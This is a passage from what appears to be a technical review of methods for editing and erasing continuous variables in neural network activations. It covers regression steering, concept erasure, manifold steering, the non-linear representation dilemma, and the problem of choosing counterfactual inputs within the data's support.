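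*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls a direction intervention-faithful to the extent that the output after an edit along it matches the correct output for the new value. It argues that unregularised regressions, which have no penalty on large coefficients, tend to find directions that fail this test. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the difference of means for interventions because it affects a model's outputs more than the direction from a logistic regression does, and corrects this direction only when measuring prediction accuracy. In the example above, inputs with high and low f differ on average only in x₁, so the difference of means points in the correct direction.

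The rescaling step that Zhou and colleagues use also helps. PCA coordinates are uncorrelated, so once they have equal variance, the coefficient of each in an ordinary least-squares regression equals its covariance with the variable. If the researcher edits all of them and then reverses the rescaling, the activation moves along its covariance with the variable, to the extent that the retained components can represent that direction. For a variable with two values, this is the direction of the difference of means. With rescaling, the edit in the example would add 1 to x₁ and leave x₂ unchanged. The regression and difference-of-means methods can therefore use the same direction, with the regression used to calculate the distance separately for each vector.

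### Setting a value and erasing it

Concept erasure removes a variable from an activation instead of setting it. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest average change that leaves every coordinate with zero covariance with the variable:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − mean of x)

The matrix W rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions, P keeps the part that correlates with the variable, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling.

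For a single numeric variable, this formula is the same as a regression edit that sets every vector's target to the variable's average, provided the regression is ordinary least squares on coordinates rescaled in this way. If the worked example meets these conditions, the average prediction is 0, and erasure changes (0.2, 0.1) by (−0.12, −0.16). The result is (0.08, −0.06), which gives a prediction of 0.24 − 0.24 = 0.

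Erasure can set a variable to only one value, while the regression edit can set it to others. Zhou and colleagues describe the two as complementary because erasure tests whether the network depends on a variable, and editing tests whether changing it has the predicted effect. *LEACE* proves that no linear classifier can recover an erased category. For a numeric variable, zero covariance with the representation means that a least-squares regression can do no better than predicting the average, although a non-linear method might still recover the value.

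Gaintseva and colleagues double the subtraction in the formula to replace a concept with its opposite. For a numeric variable with average m, this would turn a predicted value ŷ into 2m − ŷ.

### Setting the bias of a verb

Zhou and colleagues applied the regression edit to a graded property of verbs. English allows both "I gave her a book" (the double-object structure) and "I gave a book to her" (the prepositional structure), and verbs differ in how strongly they are biased towards one structure. To measure this verb bias, they divided the probability a model assigns to the prepositional sentence by the total probability of both versions, and averaged the result over many sentence pairs. A bias near 1 means that the model assigns much more probability to the prepositional structure with that verb.

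The experiment used structural priming to test whether the model uses verb bias. Structural priming is the tendency of people and language models to reuse the structure of a sentence they have just encountered, called the prime. The experiment included 22 verbs and three Llama models, which behaved alike. The detailed results are for Llama-2-13B, which has 40 layers and 5,120 numbers in each activation.

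For each prime verb and structure, they took the model's activation at the verb of a sentence that followed sentences with that verb and structure. They averaged ten such activations to make each steering vector, which they could then add to the activation at the verb of a new sentence with no preceding context. They made 50 vectors for each of the 44 combinations of verb and structure, or 2,200 in total. From layer 15 onwards, these vectors reproduced priming. Vectors from prepositional primes raised the preference for the prepositional structure in every target verb, and vectors from double-object primes lowered it. At layer 10, both kinds often shifted the preference in the same direction.

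They then reduced the vectors to 50 principal components and fitted a beta regression, a method for variables between 0 and 1, to predict the prime verb's bias. They edited the five components with the largest coefficients, but editing only one or all 50 made no significant difference. To measure the effect, they plotted the model's preference for the prepositional structure in the new sentences against the prime verb's original bias b, and fitted a line for each condition:

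| Condition | Verb bias set to | Slope of the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | b | Positive |
| Flip | 1 − b | Negative |
| Fully Biased, prepositional | 1 | Nearly flat |
| Fully Biased, double-object | 0 | Nearly flat |

Reversing the verbs' biases reversed their relation to the output, and giving all verbs the same bias removed most of the differences between them. We would expect these results if the model uses verb bias. The pattern held for both prime structures, though the line was higher for prepositional primes.

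### How far the verb-bias result reaches

The 2,200 vectors contain only 22 distinct values of verb bias. A regression with 50 coefficients could fit these values using features that identify individual verbs, without finding a general direction for bias. Zhou and colleagues tested for this by leaving out each verb in turn, fitting the regression on the other 21, and predicting the bias of the one left out. The rank correlation between predicted and true bias rose to about 0.8 around layer 10, which is good evidence for a general direction. The predictions put the left-out verbs in roughly the right order, but a verb with a predicted bias of 0.7 may not have a true bias of 0.7.

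But this correlation was weak in layers 0 to 7. The edits had effects from layer 5, which the researchers take as evidence that verb bias is available early, before the steering vectors produce reliable priming, but the edit at layer 5 may instead depend on features of the particular verbs. The evidence for a graded direction is stronger in the middle and later layers, where both the edits and the predictions for unfamiliar verbs work.

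The conditions also leave most of the response curve untested. The Fully Biased conditions use only the two ends of the range. The Flip condition uses intermediate targets, but only one for each verb. A straight line fitted to 22 verbs would slope downwards even if the model only distinguished verbs above 0.5 from those below it. Setting each verb's bias to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in turn would show the shape of the response.

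Under a logit link, no finite edit can reach a target of exactly 0 or 1, because the logits of those values are infinite. Zhou and colleagues don't name their link function or explain how they handled these targets. A common solution is to choose a target just short of 0 or 1, but the size of the edit then depends on how close the target is. Starting from 0.5, a target of 0.99 requires a change of 4.6 on the logit scale, 0.999 requires 6.9, and 0.9999 requires 9.2.

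The main pattern does not seem to depend on this detail. In an earlier workshop paper, *Causal Interventions on Continuous Features in LLMs*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank edited a single component by an amount proportional to the difference between the current and target bias. They used no link function, so targets of 0 and 1 required finite edits, and the slopes followed the same pattern. But their formula includes a free constant, so it does not guarantee that the regression's prediction reaches the target.

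Reversing the PCA also changes more than verb bias. Fifty components cannot hold everything in a vector of 5,120 numbers, and rebuilding the vector from them replaces the rest with its average over all the vectors. Zhou and colleagues describe no step that restores what is lost. Without one, even setting the bias to its current value would alter the vector. If the Unchanged condition uses the original vectors, comparing it with the other conditions measures the combined effect of the edit and this loss.

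The loss may be small, since 50 components can capture the differences between the averages of all 44 combinations of verb and structure. The loss could help flatten the lines in the Fully Biased conditions by removing information about the verb, but it would not readily explain the negative slope in the Flip condition. A researcher can avoid the loss by converting only the change Δ back to the original space and adding it to the original vector, which leaves the remainder intact.

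### An error signal that the ordinary run does not use

In people, a surprising prime has a stronger effect than an expected one. An earlier study by the same researchers found the same pattern in language models given the prime as ordinary text, which suggests that the models adapt more when their predictions are further off. The steering vectors did not reproduce this pattern. If they had, the slope in the Unchanged condition would have been negative, because a prepositional prime is more surprising with a verb that rarely takes that structure.

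To find out whether the vectors contained the necessary information, Zhou and colleagues defined an error signal

e = b − s

where s is 1 for a prepositional prime and 0 for a double-object prime. A positive error should push the model towards the double-object structure and a negative one towards the prepositional. Using ordinary least squares, they reversed the error or set it to −1 or 1, and measured how far the preference moved from the Unchanged condition. From layer 15 the shifts followed their predictions, while at layer 10 the edits had almost no effect. They conclude that the information is present and editable, but that adding an unedited vector does not make the model use it to adapt.

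The evidence that the vectors encode the error signal itself is weaker than the evidence that they encode verb bias. Because e is b minus s, any activation that encodes verb bias and prime structure along separate directions also has a direction that predicts e, even if the network never combines them. According to the paper, prime structure partly dominates the signal. This could also explain why the edits work only from layer 15, where prime structure begins to affect the output reliably.

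The predicted shifts don't settle the question either. For a double-object prime, e equals b, so the edits have these sizes:

| Error set to | Change in e | Shift towards the prepositional structure, if proportional |
|---|---|---|
| −b (reversed) | −2b | 2b |
| −1 | −(1 + b) | 1 + b |
| 1 | 1 − b | b − 1 |

The shift rises with b in all three cases, and most steeply when the error is reversed. Zhou and colleagues predicted the same order of intercepts and the steepest slope for the reversed error. They expected the slope for a target of 1 to be shallower because the preference was already close to its minimum. But the sizes of the edits alone would produce this pattern, as long as the fitted prediction varies with verb bias and moving along the direction shifts the preference. A more specific test would be to edit verb bias and prime structure separately, by amounts that produce the same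 change in e. If later layers use only the error, the two edits should have the same effect.

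## What if the variable is represented along a curve?

The edits described so far move an activation in a straight line. This works if the activations for successive values of a variable lie along a line, but sometimes they lie along a curve, such as a circle. A straight edit then passes through activations that no natural input produces. Researchers can instead fit the curve and move the activation along it. They call such a curve, or a curved surface that holds two variables, a *manifold*. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes the word as partly convention and partly hope, because no one yet knows whether real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

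### Why a straight edit leaves the circle

Suppose a network represents wind direction as a point on a circle of radius 1, so that the angle θ has coordinates (cos θ, sin θ). The points for 0° and 90° are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The midpoint of the straight line between them is (0.5, 0.5), which is √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71 from the centre. The midpoint between opposite points, such as those for 0° and 180°, is the centre. No natural activation lies there, and the centre is equally far from every point on the circle.

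In general, the midpoint between two points θ apart has radius cos(θ/2). At 10° this is 0.996, so a short straight edit stays very close to the circle. A long one also distorts the response curve, as a move from 0° to 170° shows:

| Share of the path covered | Angle on the straight line | Radius on the straight line | Angle along the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5° | 0.51 | 42.5° |
| 50% | 85° | 0.09 | 85° |
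| 75% | 165° | 0.51 | 127.5° |

The middle half of the straight line covers 160 of the 170 degrees. Even if the later layers ignored the radius and used only the angle, the output would hardly change at first, then jump, then hardly change again. A researcher could mistake this for a switch in the network.

DAS can find the plane in which the circle lies, but the researcher still has to choose a path through that plane to set a direction that no source input has.

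### Moving along a fitted curve

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* sets out a method and applies it to Llama 3.1 8B. The model answers questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", along with similar ones about months, letters and ages. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on many questions and save an activation from each, in this case at layer 28 of 32.
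2. Reduce the activations to 64 coordinates with PCA, then average those with the same correct answer, such as Wednesday. Each average is a *centroid*.
3. Fit a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, through the centroids in their known order. The spline is a function s(u) that turns a position u along the curve into an activation.
4. To move from one value to another, interpolate the position u instead of the activation.
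5. Patch the activation s(u) into the run on a base input and record the output.

If h₀ and h₁ are the activations at the two ends, u₀ and u₁ their positions on the curve, and t the share of the path covered, the two kinds of edit are

straight line: h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + th₁  
fitted curve: h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

For the circle, s(u) is (cos u, sin u). Halfway between 0° and 90°, the second formula gives s(45°) = (0.71, 0.71), which is at radius 1.

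### Paths in activations and paths in outputs

The researchers also recorded the probability the model gave to every possible answer to each question, and fitted a curve to these outputs. The model gives most of the probability to one day and much of the rest to its neighbours, so the average outputs for the seven days form a loop, as the activations do. The correlation between distances along the two curves was 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for both letters and ages. It was lower for straight-line distances between activations, at 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages.

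They then intervened in both directions. Going from activations to outputs, they moved between every pair of values in 50 steps, by both routes, and measured how far the outputs strayed from the output curve. If p is the model's output and q the nearest point on that curve, the distance at each step is

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

which is 0 when the two distributions are the same. The score accumulates this distance over the path. Going from outputs to activations, they chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. They then calculated an R² for how closely these activations followed the fitted activation curve, where 1 is an exact match.

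| Answers | Distance from natural outputs, fitted curve | Distance from natural outputs, straight line | R² of the activations found by search | R² of the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Along the fitted curve, probability moved through the intervening days in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between nonadjacent days. Near the midpoint of the line, unrelated tokens sometimes received more probability than any single valid answer.

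The first comparison favours the curve partly because of how the curve was built. The spline path from Monday to Thursday passes through the centroids for Tuesday and Wednesday, and patching in an average activation so late in the network should reproduce the usual output for those days. The search is more independent evidence because its target is defined only by the outputs. However, the researchers searched only within the first 32 PCA coordinates, which already excluded many activations unlike the natural ones.

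The same method works on a surface. When a prompt presented arbitrary words in the order of a random walk on a 5 × 5 grid, the model's activations formed a curved sheet. Moving the activations along one coordinate of the sheet changed the position along one axis of the grid and had little effect on the other.

Weekdays and grid positions are discrete, so a point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday has no correct answer. The study tests a continuous variable with a small network trained to predict the next video frame of a simulated car in a valley. The car's position runs from −1.2 to 0.6. The researchers averaged activations within narrow ranges of position, fitted a spline through the averages, and moved the activations from position −0.4 to 0.4 in 20 steps, along either the spline or a straight line. Along the spline, the predicted frames showed the car moving smoothly up the hill. Along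 the straight line, the car was blurred or in no clear place, then jumped to its final position.

The curve for the car folds back on itself, so activations for the wall on the left lie close to those for the goal on the right. Straight-line distances between activations therefore had a correlation of only 0.06 with distances along the output curve, while distances along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99. But the researchers calculated the "output" distribution over positions from the activations themselves, so the 0.99 is weak evidence that the outputs follow the activations, and the predicted frames are better evidence.

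### Steering the mean of a distribution

Moving activations along a straight line can give the variable its intended value and still change something else. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, with a standard deviation of 100, the activations lay along a curve.

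They then steered the model from a mean of 300 towards 700 by editing the last layer. Adding part of the difference between the two average activations moved the mean, but when the mean reached 500, the plotted outputs were spread much more widely than they should have been. Moving along a spline through the averages kept the standard deviation much closer to 100. If the researchers had recorded only the mean, they could have counted both edits as successes.

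The model's predictions can also spread out without an edit. When a list switched partway from a mean of 300 to one of 700, the mean of the model's predictions soon followed, but their spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. So the straight edit may put the model into something like its normal state of uncertainty after a sudden change, which would still be the wrong state for testing the effect of a mean of 500.

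A variable can be easy to read with linear probes but hard to edit by steering in a straight line. Linear probes were 87% accurate at layer 0 and 99% accurate at layer 15 at identifying which of the nine means a list had. But a probe trained to tell 300 from 350 did worse on pairs of higher means, because the direction that separates the means changes along the curve. Steering along the difference between the probes for 300 and 700 widened the distribution again. When Sarfati and colleagues blended the probes so that the direction changed gradually, the standard deviation held steady, but only for means from about 300 to 500.

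The curve also depends on other variables. The researchers had one curve for the mean, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, and another for the standard deviation, with the mean fixed at 500. Adding the two curves did not reproduce the surface for other combinations of mean and standard deviation. A curve for the mean fitted at a standard deviation of 100 therefore may not work at 50.

### Interpolated centroids and sparse autoencoders

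Bhalla and colleagues found curves for ages, temperatures, days, colours and other concepts at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. When they steered the model through points interpolated between centroids, its output probabilities changed smoothly in tasks such as describing a temperature in words or naming a colour from its numerical code.

This shows that the activations affect the output, but it is weaker evidence that the curvature matters. One of their examples moves from Wednesday to Thursday. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, neighbouring days are 51° apart and the midpoint of the straight line between them is 0.90 radii from the centre, so a straight edit would also stay near the circle. Longer moves, like those in *Manifold Steering*, better distinguish a straight path from a curved one.

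The study is mainly about sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Interpretability researchers call these directions features and often intervene by strengthening or weakening one of them. An autoencoder that described a circle compactly would use the same two or so features for every point on it. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder, and all needed many more features than the curve had dimensions. The features covered overlapping stretches of the curve. When the variable was the year, some features were active for years with the same last digit, while others tracked the decade.

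Changing one such feature moves the activation in a direction that works for only part of the variable's range. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is why steering with single features is often ineffective or unreliable. To set a continuous variable, a researcher would have to change a group of features together, in proportions that depend on the target value.

### Llama adds months in base 10

Finding that a network represents a variable on a circle does not show that it uses the circle to calculate. Llama 3.1 8B represents months on a circle, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* found that it works out which month is six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 into February, rather than by rotating August six places around the circle.

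The location of the circle was one piece of evidence. Probes found it at the input month's token in all layers. Around layer 18, the model combines the month with the number of months to add, and it does this at the last token. Right after that layer, DAS could swap the answer at the last token with 100% accuracy, but probes could not reliably find the circle there until layers 22 to 25.

Patching between tasks gave more decisive evidence. On a circle of 12 months, 9 and 21 are the same point, because both mean September. If the model represented only a position on that circle, a patch could not transfer the difference between them. But when the researchers patched activations from month questions into ordinary addition problems, the model gave different numbers for 9 and 21. It gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114 for 14. It never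 answered with a month. Even when the model had answered the month question wrongly, 63% of the patches produced the correct sum. This means many of its errors arise when it converts the sum to a month, not when it adds.

The sum lies on circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit base 10. On a circle with period T, the number n is at the angle 2πn/T. The numbers 14 and 24 are therefore at the same point on the circle with period 10, but at opposite points on the circle with period 20.

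The researchers set the sum to chosen values by editing these circles. For each period, they fitted separate linear probes for the sine and cosine of the angle, then wrote both values for the target sum into the activation. Linear methods can therefore handle a circular variable if the researcher already knows the period and uses two coordinates instead of one. The model usually gave the intended answers, but the researchers had multiplied the natural radius by ten. They think the need for such a strong edit suggests that editing these circles alone may not fully override the later computation.

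These findings limit what we can conclude from the month circle in *Manifold Steering*. That study fitted its circle in the same model at layer 28, after the model has converted the sum into a month. Its interventions are evidence that the last few layers turn a position on the circle into an answer, but they don't show how the model computes the answer. The paper notes that its interventions manipulate outputs directly, and it leaves intermediate variables to future work.

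### Can a flexible map match any causal model?

A curve gives the researcher more freedom than a line, which makes it easier to find agreement that means nothing. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show how far this can go. They replace the rotation in DAS with any invertible function and prove that some such function gives perfect interchange intervention accuracy for any network and any causal model that meet five assumptions:

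- The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
- In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order in which the causal model computes its variables.
- The network solves the task.

None of these assumptions requires the network to compute the causal model's variables. The assumption that inputs are countable holds for text. The real numbers between 0 and 1 are uncountable, but computers store numbers with limited precision, so in practice the assumption also holds for continuous inputs.

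The proof relies on a function that can behave like a lookup table. Every input produces a distinct activation, so a flexible enough function can identify the base and source inputs and map each pair to an activation that produces the output the causal model predicts. The causal model is then built into the function instead of the network. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. They also note that the theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn the function from limited data, or that it would work on new inputs.

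Their experiments still suggest that the problem is real. They trained invertible neural networks to serve as the function and tested them on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. In the task, one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. With these functions, accuracy was nearly perfect even when the language models had random weights and could not do the task. With a rotation, accuracy was nearly perfect only for the largest model, and only after its full training. On a smaller task, which asks whether two pairs of vectors are either both matched or both mismatched, the most flexible functions exceeded 80% accuracy on an untrained network.

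Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on pairs they had not used for training, so holding out pairs did not expose the problem. However, accuracy stayed near 50% for a causal model that simply copies the first vector. They attribute this to an invertible network that was too small.

### What makes a fitted curve evidence

*Manifold Steering* replies that fitting a curve to natural activations helps to rule out these empty solutions. This reply has some force, because Sutter and colleagues trained their functions to make the interventions succeed, whereas a spline is fitted using only ordinary activations and the variable's values for them. The model's output after a patch can therefore show that the spline is wrong.

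The small number of dimensions also helps. A point on a curve has one coordinate, so every input with the same value of the variable gets the same target activation, and that activation can't encode which input it came from. The 256-dimensional patch in the GPT-2 study by Pîslar and colleagues had enough dimensions to carry the whole effect of the input.

Smoothness matters only between the centroids. A smooth curve can pass through the seven days' centroids in any order, even one that starts Monday, Thursday, Sunday, so a spline that reaches them all is not evidence that the variable is represented along that curve. The researcher chooses the order, so a useful control is to shuffle it and see whether the results get worse.

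Between the centroids, the spline is a guess based on how the curve bends elsewhere. Suppose the researcher samples a wind circle of radius 1 only at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. At 45°, a closed cubic spline through these four points has a radius of 0.97, against 0.71 for the straight line. The spline is accurate here because a circle bends evenly, but it would miss a sharp corner or a loop between two samples.

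Averaging also introduces an error. If the researcher groups the wind directions into bins 60° wide, the average activation in each bin lies at a radius of 0.95, because the average of points on an arc falls inside the circle. Wider bins shrink the curve further.

The most demanding check is to hold out values of the variable, not just pairs of inputs. For example, the researcher could fit the age curve without any age from 40 to 49, patch in the point it predicts for 45, and see whether the model answers 45. If the network uses the curve, it should. A lookup table built from the same ages would have no entry for 45, though it could still pass a test on new pairs of inputs that reuse those ages.

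In a similar check, Sarfati and colleagues constructed the probe for a mean of 350 from those for 300 and 400 without retraining. This shows that the readable directions change smoothly, but not that the model uses them. For an intervention, the corresponding test would be to fit the spline to means of 300, 400, 500, 600 and 700, patch in the point for 350, and check that the output has a mean of 350 and a standard deviation of 100. Repeating the fit on an untrained network would show how often such a test succeeds by chance.

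## How are counterfactual inputs chosen within the data's support?

To set a speed to 40 m/s by patching, a researcher needs a source input in which the speed is 40 m/s. If the data contain none, the researcher has to construct one, and an unrealistic input can make the network behave in ways it never does on real data. The response curve would then be poor evidence about how the network normally works.

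### Support and domain of validity

The *support* of a dataset is the region of inputs with non-negligible probability under the distribution that produced it. The *domain of validity* of a hypothesis is the range of values over which the researcher expects the law or causal model to hold. Either can include values that the other excludes.

Suppose a network predicts braking distances, and its training data contain speeds from 10 to 30 m/s. A car that slows by a steady 8 m/s every second on a dry road stops after

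d = v²/16

metres, which is 25 m at 20 m/s and 56 m at 30 m/s. The law also holds at 40 m/s, where it gives 100 m, though the training data contain no such speed. If the data include icy roads, they also contain inputs for which this law is wrong.

| Test input | In the support? | In the law's domain? | Meaning of a mismatch between network and law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, 20 m/s | Yes | Yes | The network does not follow the law |
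| Dry road, 40 m/s | No | Yes | The network does not extend the law beyond its data |
| Icy road, 20 m/s | Yes | No | None, because the hypothesis does not cover ice |
| Icy road, 40 m/s | No | No | None, for the same reason |

A network that follows the law up to 30 m/s and then continues in a straight line would predict 94 m at 40 m/s. That error is worth reporting, but it doesn't show that the network uses a different rule between 10 and 30 m/s. Results from inside and outside the support therefore need separate scores.

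### Ordinary values in impossible combinations

A counterfactual input can combine values that rarely or never occur together, even when each variable stays within its own range. Some adults are 1.95 m tall and some weigh 45 kg, but almost nobody has both that height and that weight. Such a person would have a body mass index of 45/1.95² = 11.8, well below 18.5, the cutoff under which doctors class adults as underweight.

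Correlation makes it easier to accidentally produce a combination of values that the data lack. If two normally distributed variables have correlation ρ, fixing one shrinks the standard deviation of the other by a factor of √(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.9 this factor is 0.44, so moving one variable by its original standard deviation while holding the other fixed moves it by 2.3 of the reduced standard deviations. At ρ = 0.2 it moves by only 1.02. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (Koo, Stuart and colleagues, 2026) analyses data on seven classes of pesticide, five of which have a correlation above 0.8 with another class. Changing exposure to one class alone soon gives a combination that the data lack.

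An interchange intervention can combine values from two real inputs in a way that falls outside the data's support. Suppose the base is a person 1.55 m tall who weighs 45 kg, and the source is 1.95 m tall and weighs 92 kg. Patching only the height gives the later layers a representation of a person 1.95 m tall who weighs 45 kg. The researcher therefore has to check that the combination assumed by the causal model is plausible, as well as checking the two inputs. If it is, the researcher can also run the network directly on an input with those values and compare the result with the patched run.

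### Three ways to change one variable

Many inputs have a height of 1.95 m, so the researcher has to choose among them. Take the same base and suppose that the network recommends a drug dose of 2 mg per kilogram and ignores height. With invented but realistic weights, three common choices give these results:

| Choice | New input | Dose | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold all else fixed | 1.95 m, 45 kg | 90 mg | Does the dose depend on height itself? |
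| Find the nearest real example | 1.95 m, 68 kg | 136 mg | What dose does the most similar real person of this height get? |
| Draw the rest from its distribution given the new height | 1.95 m, 92 kg on average | 184 mg on average | What dose do people of this height get? |

The dose for the base input was 90 mg, so only holding the weight fixed shows that height has no effect. The dose increases in the other two cases come entirely from weight. But holding the weight fixed requires an input unlike any real person, and a network trained on real people may not follow its usual rule on such an input. If the network returned 110 mg, the researcher could not tell whether it uses height or handles strange inputs badly.

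The choice of source matters less if the source only supplies an activation and the patch is narrow. If a patch carries only height, every source who is 1.95 m tall should produce the same dose, because the weight still comes from the base. Researchers can test this by patching from several sources with the same height but different weights. If the doses differ, the patch carries something besides height.

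### Variables computed from many inputs

Some variables are not inputs at all. A network that receives a series of positions may calculate a velocity, and changing that velocity means changing many numbers at once. Suppose the input gives a car's position at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds as 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres, and the researcher wants a velocity of 2 m/s instead of 1. The smallest edit depends on how the researcher defines velocity:

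| Definition of velocity | New positions (m) | Speed in each second (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between first and last positions, divided by the time | −2, 1, 2, 3, 6 | 3, 1, 1, 3 |
| Slope of the best-fitting straight line | −2, 0, 2, 4, 6 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |

Each edit gives 2 m/s under its own definition, but the first produces a car that brakes and accelerates abruptly. If the training data contain only steady motion, the first input lies outside the support, even if every position in it is ordinary.

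The steady version also starts at −2 instead of 0. Starting at 0 would give 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, which has the same velocity but a different average position. If the two inputs lead to different outputs, the network uses position as well as velocity. Complex movements, such as the scaled walking motions in a radar study discussed under scoring, require changing many more numbers together.

"All else fixed" is therefore incomplete until the researcher lists what stays fixed. Keeping every position the same would also keep the velocity the same. Text poses a similar problem. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) want to measure how features of a text affect its readers while holding the rest of the text constant. A detailed enough embedding of the text predicts the feature perfectly, so no two texts share an embedding and differ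 in the feature. A cruder embedding avoids this but misses other differences between the texts. They remove information about the feature from the embedding before using it as a control.

### Positivity and small shifts

Statisticians who estimate causal effects from observational data call the relevant condition *positivity*, or overlap. For a treatment T that each person either receives or does not, it requires

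0 < P(T = 1 | X = x) < 1

for every set of background characteristics x in the population. If no patient over 80 received a drug, the data contain no direct evidence of its effect on such patients. For a continuous treatment, Ring and Schomaker (2025), in *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues*, give a version that amounts to

f(a | x) > 0 for every treatment value a and every x that occurs

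where f is the probability density of the treatment among people with characteristics x. If height is the treatment and weight the background characteristic, every height under test must occur at every weight. At 45 kg, a height of 1.95 m fails.

A positivity violation is structural if a combination of values cannot occur, and practical if it can occur but is too rare to learn from. A finite dataset contains almost none of a continuous variable's possible values. Ring and Schomaker therefore argue that practical positivity makes sense only with a rule for how close data points must be to a given value and how many nearby points are enough.

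The analogy with networks is limited because a network returns an output for any input, so a researcher can always observe its output for an input describing an impossible person. It is harder to know whether the network uses the same computation for that input as for real ones.

Shifting each value slightly places weaker requirements on the data than setting every value to the same number. Koo and colleagues study such shifts, called *modified treatment policies*, such as reducing each person's pesticide exposure by 20%. Each person's new value only has to occur among people who share their other characteristics. For example, adding 5 cm to everyone's height turns a person who is 1.55 m tall and weighs 45 kg into one who is 1.60 m tall at the same weight, which is thin but realistic.

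Even a small shift can move inputs near the edge of the range outside the support. *Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies* (2023) points out that lowering every value by the same amount must push the lowest ones outside it. The researcher can shift only the inputs that would stay within the support, but Koo and colleagues note that this changes the quantity under study. If shifting an input raises the output by 2 but a fifth of the inputs are not shifted, the average change is 1.6.

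Koo and colleagues prefer to keep the intended shift and put bounds on the average outcome at points the data don't support. They assume that the average outcome changes by at most L per unit of distance. If L is 2 and the average outcome is 10 at the nearest supported point, then at a target 3 units away it must be between 4 and 16. The researcher has to justify the choice of L. For a network, this approach could help when the causal model's prediction comes from data and is uncertain where data are lacking.

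Shifts also provide less information than a response curve. *Comparing causal parameters with many treatments and positivity violations* (2024) notes that typical methods move treatments up or down without targeting a particular value. A 5 cm shift measures the effect of height near each person's own height, but it does not directly measure the effect of making someone who is 1.55 m tall 1.95 m tall.

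### What permuting an input measures

Machine-learning researchers have a related dispute about permutation importance, a method that shuffles one input's values among the examples in a dataset and measures how much the model's error grows. Each shuffled value comes from the dataset, but it may not fit the other inputs in its new example. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that if a model includes both sex and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status means evaluating the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, and their examples include retired children.

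Hooker and Mentch simulated ten inputs, two of which had a correlation of 0.9 while the others were independent. The true output was a weighted sum of the inputs, so the correct importance of each was known. In random forests and neural networks trained on 2,000 examples, the two correlated inputs ranked above three others with the same weight, and often above an input whose weight was 20% larger. The rankings were correct when no inputs were correlated, and linear models gave the correct ranking with or without the correlation.

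A simpler simulation explains the error. The true output is x₁ plus noise, and x₂ has no effect, but the two inputs are strongly correlated. At x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.1, the correct output is 0.9. Training data are sparse near this point, so some of the random forest's decision trees use examples in which both inputs are high, and others use examples in which both are low. The forest averages the trees, which gives a prediction well below 0.9, so changing x₂ appears to affect the output.

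The method correctly detects that the forest's output depends on x₂ at that point, but this doesn't show that x₂ matters when the forest predicts real cases. Interventions on networks carry the same risk. If an effect appears only at unsupported inputs, the researcher has learned only how the network extrapolates.

One remedy is to add up the effects of small changes. *Accumulated local effects*, a method that Borgonovo and colleagues build on, divides a variable's range into narrow intervals. For the real examples in each interval, it changes the variable from the interval's lower end to its upper end and averages the change in output. Adding these averages from left to right gives a curve over the whole range without moving any example further than one interval.

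The curve combines different examples at different points. For height, the steps near 1.55 m come mostly from light people and those near 1.95 m mostly from heavy people. If the effect of height depends on weight, the curve describes neither group across the full range.

### Conditional and interventional attribution

Researchers also disagree about whether to hold other inputs fixed or let them follow the data. Much of this dispute concerns Shapley values, which divide among the inputs the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. The method reveals the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with its average effect on the prediction. At each step, *interventional* attribution fills in the unrevealed inputs with values drawn from their overall distribution, while *conditional* attribution draws the values from their distribution given the revealed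 inputs.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the interventional version with a small example. A function returns x₁ and ignores x₂. The two inputs are always equal, and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. Suppose both are 1. Before either is revealed, the expected output is ½. Under the conditional version, revealing x₂ first raises the expectation to 1, because x₁ must also be 1. Revealing x₂ second adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, x₂ gets a credit of ¼, although the function never uses it. The interventional version gives x₂ no credit, but it has to evaluate the function at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, a combination that never occurs in the data.

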